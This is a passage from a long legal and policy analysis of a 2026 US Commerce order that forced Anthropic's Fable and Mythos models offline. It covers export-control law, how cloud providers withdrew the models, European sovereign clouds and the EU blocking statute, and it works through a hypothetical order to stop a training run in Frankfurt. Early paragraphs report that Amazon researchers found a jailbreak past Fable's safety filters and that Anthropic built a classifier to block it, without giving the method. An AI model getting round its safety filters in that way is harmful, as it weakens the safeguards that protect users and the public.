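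Some outside experts supported Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions a system's defenders would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists signed an open letter backing the company, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story in Dawn.

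Anthropic's evidence about the particular flaws is fairly convincing, although the company ran the comparison itself and had an interest in the result. The evidence is less convincing about the wider risk. Anthropic had described Mythos as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable was the same system with filters added. Officials could reasonably worry that one small gap in the filters meant there were larger ones. A US official told Axios that the government had done its own tests, but the government has not published them.

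Anthropic eventually trained a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests and answers, which blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. This is hard to reconcile with the official's account that CAISI rejected the first fixes, unless the researchers thought the safeguards were strong but not strong enough for this model.

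### Why a rule about foreigners stopped everyone

Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the copy quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic needed a licence to supply a German working in Chicago as well as one in Berlin, because the "deemed export" rule treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

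The letter took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check the nationality of its hundreds of millions of users as they logged in, so it could comply only by shutting out Americans as well. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, phoned Lutnick that evening and said the models would have to go offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios's account of the call.

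Export law would not have let Lutnick ban Americans from using the models at home, since an export needs a foreign destination or recipient. Americans lost access anyway because Anthropic could not separate them from foreign users. A suspension order could not rely on this effect, because an American laboratory could have its American staff continue a training run.

### What the cloud companies did with their copies

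Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offered Fable through their cloud services. Amazon offered it in two regions, northern Virginia and Stockholm, according to the AWS launch announcement. At 9:26 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, about four hours after Lutnick's letter arrived, AWS posted a notice saying that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models "for all users in all regions". Pingoru, a site that tracks service failures, preserves the notice in *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026).

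Microsoft's software development site, GitHub (2026), suspended Fable in its Copilot coding assistant the same day, also following Anthropic's announcement. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) reported that Microsoft's Foundry service lost the model too, and that sessions already in progress began to fail. Google does not appear to have said when it switched off its copy.

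Amazon restored the model quickly. In Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), an engineer at the Japanese cloud consultancy got an answer from Fable through Amazon's Virginia region at about 2:50 a.m. Eastern time on 1 July. By then Amazon listed the model as active in five regions, including Ireland and Tokyo but no longer Stockholm. GitHub announced Fable's return to Copilot later that day. Access was returning on all three companies' clouds when Constellation Research published *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

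AWS's notice is the best evidence here that a hyperscaler can withdraw a specific product from a European region within hours of an order from Washington. But AWS was acting on its supplier's request, and nothing indicates that Commerce also sent letters to the cloud companies. Amazon therefore did not have to decide whether to obey the government against a customer's wishes, or its European subsidiaries whether American law bound them.

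### How the letter worked

BIS can use an is-informed letter to impose a licence requirement without the public rule and comment period that a change in export controls normally involves. The recipient may not carry out the transactions described in the letter unless BIS grants a licence, even while its application is pending. In his letter, Lutnick explained how Anthropic could apply and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it disobeyed. He later withdrew the requirement, so Anthropic did not need a licence.

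BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell its H20 AI chip to China. In May 2025 BIS sent letters to Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens restricting their sales of chip-design software there. It withdrew the software letters in early July, and Nvidia said later that month that officials had promised to license the H20.

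Those companies could comply by halting business with one country and continuing elsewhere. The software letters are somewhat closer to the Anthropic case, because chip designers depend on continuing updates and support. But Lutnick's 2026 letter covered every country and made Anthropic withdraw a service that people were already using. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds.

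Lutnick cited two powers. Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

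Neither power alone fits the letter. Section 4817 is not limited to particular countries, but Congress required a process that includes consulting other agencies and notifying the public. Section 744.22(b) allows an immediate private notice, but it covers a short list of countries that does not include Canada or Sweden. Lutnick in effect combined the broad coverage of the first with the speed of the second. He could argue that a narrower ban would fail because Chinese or Russian intelligence officers might use the models through accounts in friendly countries. That would be a reason for strict checks on foreign users, but less obviously a reason for locking out Anthropic's own staff.

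Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House raised some of these problems in an 18 June letter to Lutnick, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the process in section 4817 and, if not, why it thought it could skip that process. They also asked what facts supported the military-intelligence finding and whether other available models had the same abilities. They requested answers by 26 June.

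### Whether using a model exports it

Export controls fit a model's weights quite well, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the weights the "cleanest fit" for export law. Sending them to another country moves technology across a border, and a foreign employee who can open them in California has also received the technology. But ordinary users of a hosted model never get the weights. They send a question to the developer's or cloud provider's machines and receive an answer.

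For the letter to cover those users, Commerce had to treat access to the running model as an export or, for foreigners inside the United States, as a "release" of its technology. Mayer Brown points out that three BIS opinions on cloud computing reached the opposite conclusion, and that the pending Remote Access Security Act would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had this power.

The Commerce Department has not published a defence of its view, but outside lawyers have suggested what it might argue. The EAR define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably includes answers that would help someone carry out a cyberattack. When a user abroad receives such an answer, information has plainly left the country. If Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop those answers, Commerce could claim that it had to block all foreign access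 to keep them from being exported. On this argument, the ban's legality depends partly on who was right about the jailbreak.

*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, objects that Lutnick restricted the models themselves without mentioning particular answers. He also did not identify the controlled items that the models would help anyone develop. Answers that nobody has yet requested are at most a potential release, which BIS said in 2016 was not enough.

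Commerce might also point to distillation, in which a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and uses the answers to train another model. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, access to the model may eventually be nearly as useful as a copy. The Harvard essay counters by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers can sometimes work backwards from object code, the version a computer runs, to the source code that people write. Yet the EAR do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

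That comparison is strong because BIS had to distinguish a product from the knowledge behind it, and did so in a way that favours Anthropic. Anthropic could also use the government's argument in its own defence. The EAR do not apply to software that is already widely available to the public, and the Harvard essay suggests this might have excused Anthropic. If letting people use Fable released its technology, Anthropic had arguably released it to the whole world on 9 June, and if not, there was no export to license.

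These lawyers expressed different degrees of doubt. Rozenshtein found the legal framework "facially plausible", but he wrote on 15 June, before the letter's text was public. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" and might also violate the First Amendment. A court would probably have been more willing to uphold a licence requirement for sending the weights abroad than one for every conversation with a foreigner. BIS was more cautious in its November rule on chips, which does not depend on treating remote use as an export.

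AWS offered Fable in Stockholm, although Rozenshtein assumed that the weights stayed on Anthropic's servers and Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, wrote that they never left American territory. If the model ran there, a copy of the weights was in Sweden, and sending it was an export in the ordinary sense. The letter could clearly stop Anthropic from sending another copy. To stop people from using the existing one, Commerce would still have needed its argument about access, or would have had to show that each use transferred the weights to someone new.

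The same distinction would matter for an American laboratory training a model in Frankfurt. Its engineers would send code, and perhaps earlier versions of the model, to Germany. BIS could require a licence for those shipments without claiming that remote use is an export, and ECRA, unlike IEEPA, does not require a foreign interest in the property. But machines that already had the code and data could keep running. The letter would disrupt the training only if the laboratory needed to send something new, such as a software fix, or if it read the letter as cautiously as Anthropic did and stopped the run itself.

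### The customer that sued

Anthropic said publicly that the order was disproportionate, but obeyed it. The company was already suing the government over the Pentagon's designation, so it was not generally afraid of litigation. But it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing, and executives who kept the models running would have risked prosecution. Anthropic could also hope that fixing the jailbreak would settle the matter faster than asking a judge to rule on the meaning of "release".

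One of Anthropic's customers did sue the US government. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, filed its case in Washington on 23 June. The company is American, but some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. In The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), it describes the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that nobody could give back the competitive position it was losing. An AI developer whose training run had stopped would make much the same argument.

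Legion asked the court to cancel the order, and planned to seek an injunction in the meantime. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), it argued that the government had exceeded what ECRA, IEEPA and the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make decisions, allow. It also invoked the exemption for informational materials. The Administrative Procedure Act claim faced an obstacle because ECRA exempts the department's export control decisions from that act's judicial review provisions. Legion would have done better to argue that Lutnick had acted outside ECRA altogether.

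The court does not appear to have ruled on Legion's claims. The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which ended the harm that an injunction would have prevented. The legal theory behind the letter therefore remains untested, and a future secretary could use it again.

It is hard to say whether Anthropic was right to negotiate. Access to Fable began to return 19 days after the letter. TikTok won an injunction faster in 2020, but it had advance notice of the ban and a good argument from the wording of IEEPA. A judge might have hesitated to overrule officials who said that foreign spies could turn a product into a weapon. Because Anthropic obeyed first, even a quick court victory would have come after the shutdown, when the government already had everything it wanted in the short term.

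### How close the shutdown came to a suspension order

Fable went offline less than five hours after the letter arrived, whereas Microsoft took days to cut off Nayara Energy and Amsterdam Trade Bank. Lutnick's letter named two products, so Anthropic had no sanctions list to check. The company had also known since the early afternoon that the government wanted the models offline.

The failure of that earlier demand suggests that the formal order mattered. Officials asked Anthropic to remove the models within 90 minutes and it did not, even though it must have known they could make trouble for it. It complied once it had a signed letter backed by penalties. A cloud provider that wanted to keep its customer could likewise decline to stop a training run if the government telephoned without legal authority behind the call.

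Switching off the two models was technically much easier than stopping a training run, because nobody had to find a particular job among thousands of machines, save its state or prevent a restart. Cloud companies routinely add and remove models from their services, and a customer who loses one can switch to another. Most of Anthropic's users still had Claude Opus 4.8. Lutnick did not order Anthropic to delete the models' weights or stop training other models, and its American staff could go on studying and improving the two it had switched off.

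Anthropic also controlled the product that the government wanted to remove. Under a suspension order, a provider would instead have to act against its own customer, who might be copying checkpoints and preparing a lawsuit. Amazon had no such conflict on 12 June, because the customer had asked it to switch off the model, but it had helped start the affair. An AI developer that rents chips from a hyperscaler should consider that the provider's researchers might test its models and that the provider's executives can contact the Treasury.

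The response abroad is also weak evidence of how a European government would treat a suspension order. The shutdown cut off foreign companies and allied institutions that were using the models, including Britain's AI Security Institute, which had been testing them. Leaders discussed AI with Trump and Amodei at the G7 summit in France the following week, and allies there called for cooperation on safety standards. But no foreign government is known to have ordered Amazon to keep Fable running in Stockholm, and no foreign court appears to have been asked to do so. The Swedish government had little to requisition because Anthropic had withdrawn its own product, and the controls ended before a dispute could get very far.

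A Swedish company with a training run in the same region would give its government a much better reason to intervene. The company would lose its own work, on machines in its own country, because of an order that neither it nor its government had agreed to.

### Amodei's proposal for a power to block training

In its statement on 12 June, Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe releases through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but said this order did not meet that standard. Days before the letter, Amodei had argued in an essay that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model if outside assessment showed unacceptable risks. Rozenshtein quotes him as also wanting protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

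The lack of such a process mattered more because the letter also affected other companies. One person familiar with the matter told Axios it was "a de-facto licensing regime." Two weeks later, another developer released its new models only to a small group of partners at the government's request, Mayer Brown reported. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was still on hold in early July while the company held daily technical discussions with officials. The government had neither sent OpenAI a public order it could challenge nor published the standard a model had to meet.

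Amodei went further in November 2026 with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined a law that would let the government block risky training as well as releases. Leading developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. They would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic would use the rules to protect itself from competitors.

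Legal authority over AI training would solve several problems with Lutnick's letter. Officials would not have to describe a conversation with a chatbot as an export, or find a foreign interest in an American company's work. Evaluators inside the laboratory could warn officials about a dangerous training run before it finished. If Congress wrote the law to bind American developers wherever they train, the government could order a laboratory in San Francisco to stop a run in Frankfurt, and the cloud provider would have to act only if the laboratory refused.

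Amodei's outline would do much less about the other two imagined customers, a European company training in the same building and the Dutch subsidiary of a Chinese group, because neither would be an American developer. To stop them, Congress would have to extend the power to the cloud providers that rent them chips, which would revive the conflict with European governments that a law about American laboratories could largely avoid.

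## European sovereign clouds: services designed to resist foreign orders

A sovereign cloud is a cloud service designed to make a foreign government's orders harder to carry out. Propp (2026), in *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act*, reports the European Commission's estimate that Microsoft, Amazon and Google control more than 70% of the European cloud market. He traces Europe's worry about an American "kill switch" to the 2025 sanctions on International Criminal Court officials.

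Microsoft, Amazon and Google all now offer some protection against suspension orders. Microsoft has made legal promises about its existing data centres, Amazon has built a separate European cloud, and several European companies run clouds on Microsoft's or Google's software. How well each arrangement would resist an order depends mainly on who employs the people who can stop a machine, and on whether the American company can send commands itself. It also depends on how long the service could run without American updates and whether the operator is a US person.

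### Microsoft's promise to go to court

On 30 April 2025, Microsoft promised to "promptly and vigorously contest" any government's order to suspend or cease its cloud operations in Europe. A year later, the promise was legally binding in its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission, according to *One year on*, a progress report by two Microsoft executives (Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel, 2026).

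IEEPA protects a provider that obeys an order, but Microsoft's promise gives it a reason to resist, because a European government could now sue Microsoft for obeying without contesting the order. An AI developer has no such claim unless it negotiated the same clause. The clause might also not cover an order against one customer's training run, since "cloud operations in Europe" suggests a much larger shutdown.

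Microsoft also did not promise to keep the machines running while it sued. Executives who ignored an IEEPA order would risk prosecution, so the company would probably stop the run first and then ask a judge to lift the order. Directions on Microsoft (2025), a firm that analyses the company, objected that the promise to sue is only useful if the US government obeys its own courts. That is a fair worry about a long shutdown of a ministry's systems, but stopping a training run while the case was heard would give the government what it wanted even if it obeyed every ruling.

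Microsoft also said it would store copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use them if a court ever required it to suspend services. Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel report a continuity partnership with the German company Delos Cloud, but they do not mention the Swiss copies. To run a cloud from the code, the partners would also need engineers who understood it, access to the data centres, and the passwords and encryption keys that control the machines. They might restore a government's email this way after some weeks, but they could not prevent a training run from being interrupted.

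The US government might also try to use export law to stop a partner from taking the code from Switzerland to Germany. It would first need to show that the law covered the code, and Microsoft's partners would presumably argue that they already had the right to use it.

#### European directors and European approval

Microsoft has put a board of only European nationals in charge of its European data centre operations. Its engineers need approval from staff living in Europe before they can remotely access systems that store or process European customers' data. European staff monitor that access, which is recorded in a log that is hard to alter.

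Under the approval rule, an engineer in Seattle could need a European employee's permission to access a machine in Frankfurt. It is less clear whether the rule applies to the control plane, which can stop machines without an engineer logging in. Both the engineer and the European employee work for Microsoft, and the American parent still owns the European companies whose operations the board oversees.

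Some of Microsoft's other protections do little to prevent suspension. Customers can encrypt their data with keys that Microsoft does not hold, which would stop the company from reading a checkpoint, but Microsoft could still switch off the chips and refuse to release the encrypted file.

#### The testimony to the French Senate

On 10 June 2025 a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs. A senator asked whether he could guarantee under oath that Microsoft would never hand French citizens' data to the US government without the French authorities' explicit agreement. The question concerned data that public bodies had entrusted to Microsoft through UGAP, the French state's purchasing agency. Carniaux said he could not guarantee it, but that it had never happened. He added that Microsoft challenged unfounded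 requests but had to comply with valid ones.

This exchange, which people often cite as proof that American companies cannot offer a sovereign cloud, was about disclosure. The CLOUD Act governs disclosure, but a suspension order would need a different law. Carniaux's answer is still relevant because, like the 2025 commitments, it shows that Microsoft expects to contest an American order and obey it if it loses.

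### Amazon's separate cloud in Brandenburg

Amazon opened the AWS European Sovereign Cloud on 15 January 2026, with its first region in Brandenburg, Germany. Amazon's *AWS launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and announces expansion across Europe* (2026) describes it as "physically and logically separate" from the company's other regions. The technology site Thurrott's *Amazon Launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud* reports that only EU residents working in the EU operate it, and quotes an Amazon employee saying that technical controls prevent access from outside the EU.

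If those controls work as Amazon describes, an engineer in Seattle could not stop a machine in Brandenburg. The American parent would have to persuade or instruct people in Germany to do it. That would remove the remote control that made an ordinary cloud region much easier for a US order to reach than a factory in France was in 1982.

Amazon also makes the strongest claim about how long its cloud could run in isolation. Its *AWS unveils new sovereign controls and governance structure*, from June 2025, states that the design allows the cloud to run "indefinitely" if it loses its connection to the rest of the world. Authorised staff in the EU have independent access to a copy of the source code, so they could repair the software without help from Amazon's headquarters in Seattle. The claim covers a lost connection, but staff would be in a different position if their employer ordered them to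 suspend a customer's workload.

Amazon owns the companies that manage the service, though they are incorporated in Germany. According to Briefly's *AWS flips switch on Euro cloud as sovereignty fears mount*, a news summary, they consist of a new parent company and three subsidiaries. An AWS vice president, Stefan Hoechbauer, runs the service, and its advisory board has three Amazon employees and two independent members.

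The German companies are not ordinarily US persons, but some of their employees could be. An American citizen living in Berlin satisfies a residence rule but would still be bound by US sanctions. A rule requiring EU citizenship would exclude most such people, but not dual citizens.

### Clouds that European companies run on American software

In the third arrangement, the American company supplies the software and a European company runs the service. Capgemini and Orange set up Bleu in France to offer Microsoft's cloud and office products. Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP, is doing the same for Germany's public sector, with German staff and data centres. S3NS, which the French defence group Thales controls, offers Google's cloud technology.

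Bleu and S3NS were designed to meet SecNumCloud, a demanding French security standard that sets technical rules and limits foreign ownership. A single company based outside the EU may hold at most 24% of a certified provider, and all such companies together may hold at most 39%. Microsoft or Google therefore cannot use shareholder votes to make the operator suspend a customer's workloads.

An order addressed to Microsoft would not bind Bleu or Delos, which are neither US persons nor owned by one. But the US government could forbid Microsoft from sending them updates, support or new licences. Their services would then become less secure and harder to repair, and public bodies would eventually have to leave them. CISPE's *Appendix 2 Resilience Controls* (2026), a standard from a trade association of cloud providers in Europe, addresses this risk. If a foreign software publisher will not guarantee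 continued maintenance, the provider must show that it can maintain, operate or replace the software well enough for "minimal viable functionality". A service that meets this requirement could still be unable to manage thousands of AI chips.

A hospital or tax office has to know that its systems will work for years, but a developer might need only another two months to finish a training run. Many security updates could wait that long on a cluster with few outside connections. The operator would need spare chips and people able to repair faults, and a licence check built into the software could still stop the run if it needed a reply from a server in the United States.

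Few AI developers could use these clouds today. Delos is for the German public sector, and Bleu is aimed mainly at public bodies and essential services. It is also unclear whether any of the three, or Amazon's new cloud, has 20,000 AI chips to rent. The imagined training run is in an ordinary European region, where most capacity of that size is likely to be.

| | Microsoft's European regions | AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Bleu, S3NS and Delos |
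|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs the people able to stop a machine? | Microsoft, in Europe and the United States | Amazon's German companies | European companies |
| Can the American company send commands? | Probably, though engineers need European approval for some access | Not from outside the EU, according to Amazon | Apparently not in normal operation |
| How long could the service run without it? | Unknown | "Indefinitely", according to Amazon | Unknown, though perhaps long enough to finish a training run |
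| Is the operator a US person? | The parent is, but its European subsidiaries ordinarily are not | Ordinarily not, but a US person owns it | No |
| Likely effect on a suspension order | A lawsuit, probably after the machines stop | A delay while the parent tries to get German managers to act | Could defeat an order addressed only to the American supplier |

No government is known to have tested any of these arrangements with a suspension order. The two most relevant claims, that Amazon's cloud would run indefinitely and that Microsoft's partners could take over its code, come from the companies selling the services.

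### Whether American ownership defeats the separation

Critics argue that an operator with an American owner remains exposed however carefully it separates its staff and systems, because American courts have jurisdiction over the owner and the owner's shares give it power over the operator. Thurrott mentions lingering concerns about the CLOUD Act for this reason. Because the legal test is whether a company controls the data, Amazon might have to retrieve data from Brandenburg even if no engineer in Seattle could copy it. A president could similarly use IEEPA to order the parent to do everything in its power to stop a workload.

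The providers reply that local law governs local operations. Microsoft points out that its European data centres "aren't on wheels" and are subject to European governments. Amazon relies on its German companies, its technical barriers and its staff in the EU. Both companies have strong commercial reasons to resist, because many European customers would leave a provider that complied with even one shutdown order.

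The critics have the better legal argument, though the providers' practical argument is also good. Suppose Amazon's American parent were ordered to stop a customer's job in Brandenburg and passed the order to its German subsidiary. Shareholders of a GmbH, the usual German limited company, can generally give its managing directors binding instructions. The directors may refuse an instruction that would make them break the law, but stopping a job ordinarily would not, particularly if the customer's contract allowed suspension at a government's request. The parent could also replace directors who refused, but it would need new ones willing to act and staff willing to follow them.

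That might take several days, giving the German government time to intervene, as France did in the weeks before Dresser France's shipment in 1982. Amazon's managers could tell the government about the American order before the machines stopped. The government could then forbid them to carry it out, which would give them a legal reason to refuse the parent company's instruction. Amazon's arrangement could therefore defeat an order if Germany intervened in time, but would otherwise probably only delay it.

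European ownership removes a foreign shareholder's vote, but foreign governments can still put pressure on a provider in other ways. SAP, Capgemini, Orange and Thales all do business in the United States. Propp notes that the French provider OVH has acknowledged complying with the CLOUD Act and similar foreign laws, and that Canadian prosecutors ordered it to supply data for a criminal case. Under BIS's November 2026 rule, an operator such as Bleu would risk its supply of American chips if it provided a large cluster to the Dutch subsidiary of a Chinese group.

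How much a sovereign cloud protects against US orders also depends on the customer. A European developer would gain the most, because the US government would have no easy way to reach it except through its provider. The benefit would be small for an American laboratory, since the government could order the laboratory itself to stop.

Owning the machines is a customer's surest technical protection. Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel describe Microsoft software that runs AI models on a customer's own equipment with no outside connection. Microsoft could not switch off such a system remotely, and the US government could put pressure on the customer only through its need for updates and new chips. But a developer that could afford over $1 billion of chips and a building to house them would not need to rent computing capacity.

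### The EU's blocking statute

European law could help a local manager refuse an American instruction by making it illegal to obey. The EU's blocking statute, a regulation from 1996, does this for a list of foreign laws. Companies incorporated in the EU may not comply with any requirement or prohibition based on a listed law, whether directly, through a subsidiary or by deliberately doing nothing. European courts may not enforce foreign judgments that give effect to those laws, and a company harmed by the application of those laws can sue to recover its losses. The Commission can allow a company to comply if refusing would seriously damage the company's interests or the EU's.

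This rule would bind Amazon's Luxembourg and German companies because they are incorporated in the EU, but it would not bind their American parent. The parent could therefore be prosecuted in the United States for failing to carry out an order, while its subsidiary could be fined in Germany for helping to carry it out.

The statute covers only the laws on its list. The listed American laws mainly concern Cuba and Iran. They include OFAC's Iran regulations, which rest on IEEPA, but not IEEPA itself, so a new emergency order about AI training would not be covered automatically. The Commission can add laws, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then have time to object. When the United States brought back its Iran sanctions in 2018, the Commission adopted its additions on 6 June and they took effect on 7 August. A suspension order would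 halt customers' workloads long before a process of that length ended, unless the EU had acted in advance.

#### Bank Melli's telephone lines

The EU Court of Justice explained the statute's effect in *Bank Melli Iran v. Telekom Deutschland*, decided on 21 December 2021. Bank Melli, an Iranian state-owned bank, had a branch in Hamburg that bought telephone and internet services from Telekom Deutschland. The United States put the bank back on its sanctions list in November 2018. Later that month Telekom ended all its contracts with the bank with immediate effect, although the bank had been paying its bills. Telekom was a German company with a German parent, but its corporate group earned about half its revenue in the United States.

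A Hamburg court quickly ordered Telekom to keep providing the services until the ordinary notice periods ran out. Telekom then gave ordinary notice, which German law allowed without a stated reason. Another Hamburg court asked the Court of Justice whether the blocking statute prevented this.

The judges ruled that the statute applies even without an order from an American authority, so a provider can violate it by cutting off a customer as a precaution. A company may still end a contract without giving reasons, but if the evidence suggests that it was complying with a listed law, it must prove that it had another motive. This would help cloud customers, who usually cannot see a provider's discussions with the US government.

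A national court may also cancel the termination and so restore the service. It must first consider whether doing so would affect the company disproportionately, including through losses it might suffer in the United States. The court may take into account the company's failure to ask the Commission for permission to comply. A hyperscaler facing criminal charges and the loss of its American business would have a stronger claim to hardship than almost any other company, so the customer could lose even if the law were listed.

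The case also shows that European ownership does not remove the fear of American sanctions, since Telekom acted without an order from Washington. Propp judges that the blocking statute has not been "notably effective in practice". The Hamburg court's temporary order may be the most encouraging part of the case for operators of training runs, because the bank got its services back while the legal argument went on for three more years. However, a telephone line is much easier to restore than an interrupted computation.

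### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026, nine days before Anthropic switched off Fable and Mythos. The Act would set four levels of independence for cloud services sold to public bodies. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* argues that the shutdown gave the proposal more urgency than any official announcement could have.

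The proposal has a clause that closely fits a suspension order. A provider under foreign control would have to take legal, technical and organisational measures to prevent a foreign country or company from disrupting its service in order to reach the second level. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would also require the provider to show that its foreign owner could not make it comply with another country's sanctions, embargoes or "equivalent legal or administrative measures". Measures that are legitimate under EU or national law are exempt, so a provider could still cut off a customer that the EU had also sanctioned.

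Lawyers disagree about whether American companies could meet this standard. The law firm Pinsent Masons thinks the hyperscalers' existing services are likely to satisfy the first two levels. Propp thinks the second level deliberately puts them in a difficult position, because American law can require exactly what the clause forbids. The text seems to call for auditors to examine both technical barriers and what a provider's owner could legally be made to do. An auditor who looked mainly at technical barriers might approve Amazon's Brandenburg cloud, but considering Amazon's legal obligations would make approval much harder.

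At the third level, a provider could not normally be under foreign control. The Commission could make an exception for companies from an approved country, but only if that country had no measures in place to compel a provider to "degrade or disrupt" its service. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) applies this condition to the country's laws, so IEEPA alone would probably disqualify the United States, even though the US government has never used its laws in this way.

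Bleu, S3NS and Delos might qualify for the third level because Europeans control them, but they would probably fail the fourth. *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (Covington, Inside Global Tech, 2026) explains that a provider at that level must show that no foreign company has effective control over how its software is designed, developed or maintained. Because the levels do not cover hardware, a cloud could reach the highest one while depending entirely on American chips, which BIS can restrict.

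The proposal would do little for a private AI developer, because it sets conditions for selling to public bodies and does not create a general offence of obeying a foreign order. Private companies in critical sectors could assess their own cloud providers in a similar way, and the Commission could later require some of these companies to do so. Even public buyers could use an unapproved provider if they found no reasonable alternative or the approved ones were disproportionately expensive. According to Propp, the Commission expects about 70% of public contracts to need only the first level, which has no rule against foreign disruption.

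American and European critics object to the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act for opposite reasons. In *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, a statement from the technology industry association CCIA, Peters (2026) calls the act discriminatory and warns that it could severely fragment the market. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Irion (2026) and Zuzanna Warso argue that the act is more likely to preserve the current market than to change it. The Commission's figures support Irion and Warso, at least for the many contracts that would stay at the first level.

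Members of the European Parliament presented a report on the proposal in November 2026, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026). The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still listed the proposal as legislation in progress on 18 November. Parliament and the Council must both approve it. Governments would then have a year to decide which public services need the higher levels, and up to another year to move any that have to change provider.

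## A worked example: ordering one training run in Europe to stop

Suppose officials in Washington decide on a Wednesday that a training run must stop by the weekend. The run is using 20,000 chips in an American hyperscaler's ordinary Frankfurt region. The officials must choose a legal power, find the run, write an order and get someone to carry it out. The technical steps below follow AWS's design because AWS publishes a detailed account of how its regions work. Microsoft's or Google's design could differ.

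### Choosing a power for each customer

If the customer is the Dutch subsidiary of a Chinese group, the best choice is an IEEPA order addressed to the provider. BIS's November 2026 rule would be simpler if the subsidiary were still asking for chips, but a provider that was already running the job when the rule took effect has until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

The president could rely on the emergency declared in 2019 over foreign technology. But the Harvard Law Review essay on Fable says that order is a poor fit for restricting access to American models, because its purpose was to control imports. A customer could make the same argument about access to American chips. The president could avoid that argument by declaring a new emergency the same day, and the threat from a Chinese AI developer would be fairly easy to describe. The essay also notes that OFAC has no direct equivalent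 of the is-informed letter, so the executive order should let the Secretary of Commerce send private instructions to a single company.

OFAC could then designate the subsidiary once the machines had stopped, so that no other American provider could take over the job.

For the European company, the president would need to declare a new emergency and issue the same kind of direct order. Designating the company would probably ruin it, when officials only wanted to pause its training run. An is-informed letter would have little to regulate, because the chips are already in Germany and BIS's power over remote use is unsettled. The main difficulty would be explaining why a European firm's model is an extraordinary threat to the United States. If officials could not do that convincingly, they would do better to ask the company's own government for help.

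IEEPA requires a foreign interest in the property, so stopping the American laboratory would take a different approach. BIS could avoid that requirement by sending the laboratory an is-informed letter. The letter would forbid the laboratory to send more code, data or versions of the model to Frankfurt without a licence. BIS would have to justify it with the powers Lutnick cited in June. A finding that foreign military intelligence might obtain the model would be much easier to defend if the warning concerned theft rather than the model's own behaviour.

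Such a letter would stop the run quickly only if the laboratory reacted as cautiously as Anthropic did. If the laboratory kept training, officials could then issue an IEEPA order to the provider, based on the German subsidiary's ownership of the machines. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, doubt that courts would let a president use IEEPA to force American developers into a review system. Stopping an American company's training run would require at least as broad a reading of the statute.

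### Two laws that fit badly

The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) gives presidents broad power over American industry, but mainly to make companies supply things, whereas a suspension order would make a cloud provider stop supplying a customer. Title I lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and put them first, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened in February to use the DPA to make Anthropic provide its technology on the Pentagon's terms.

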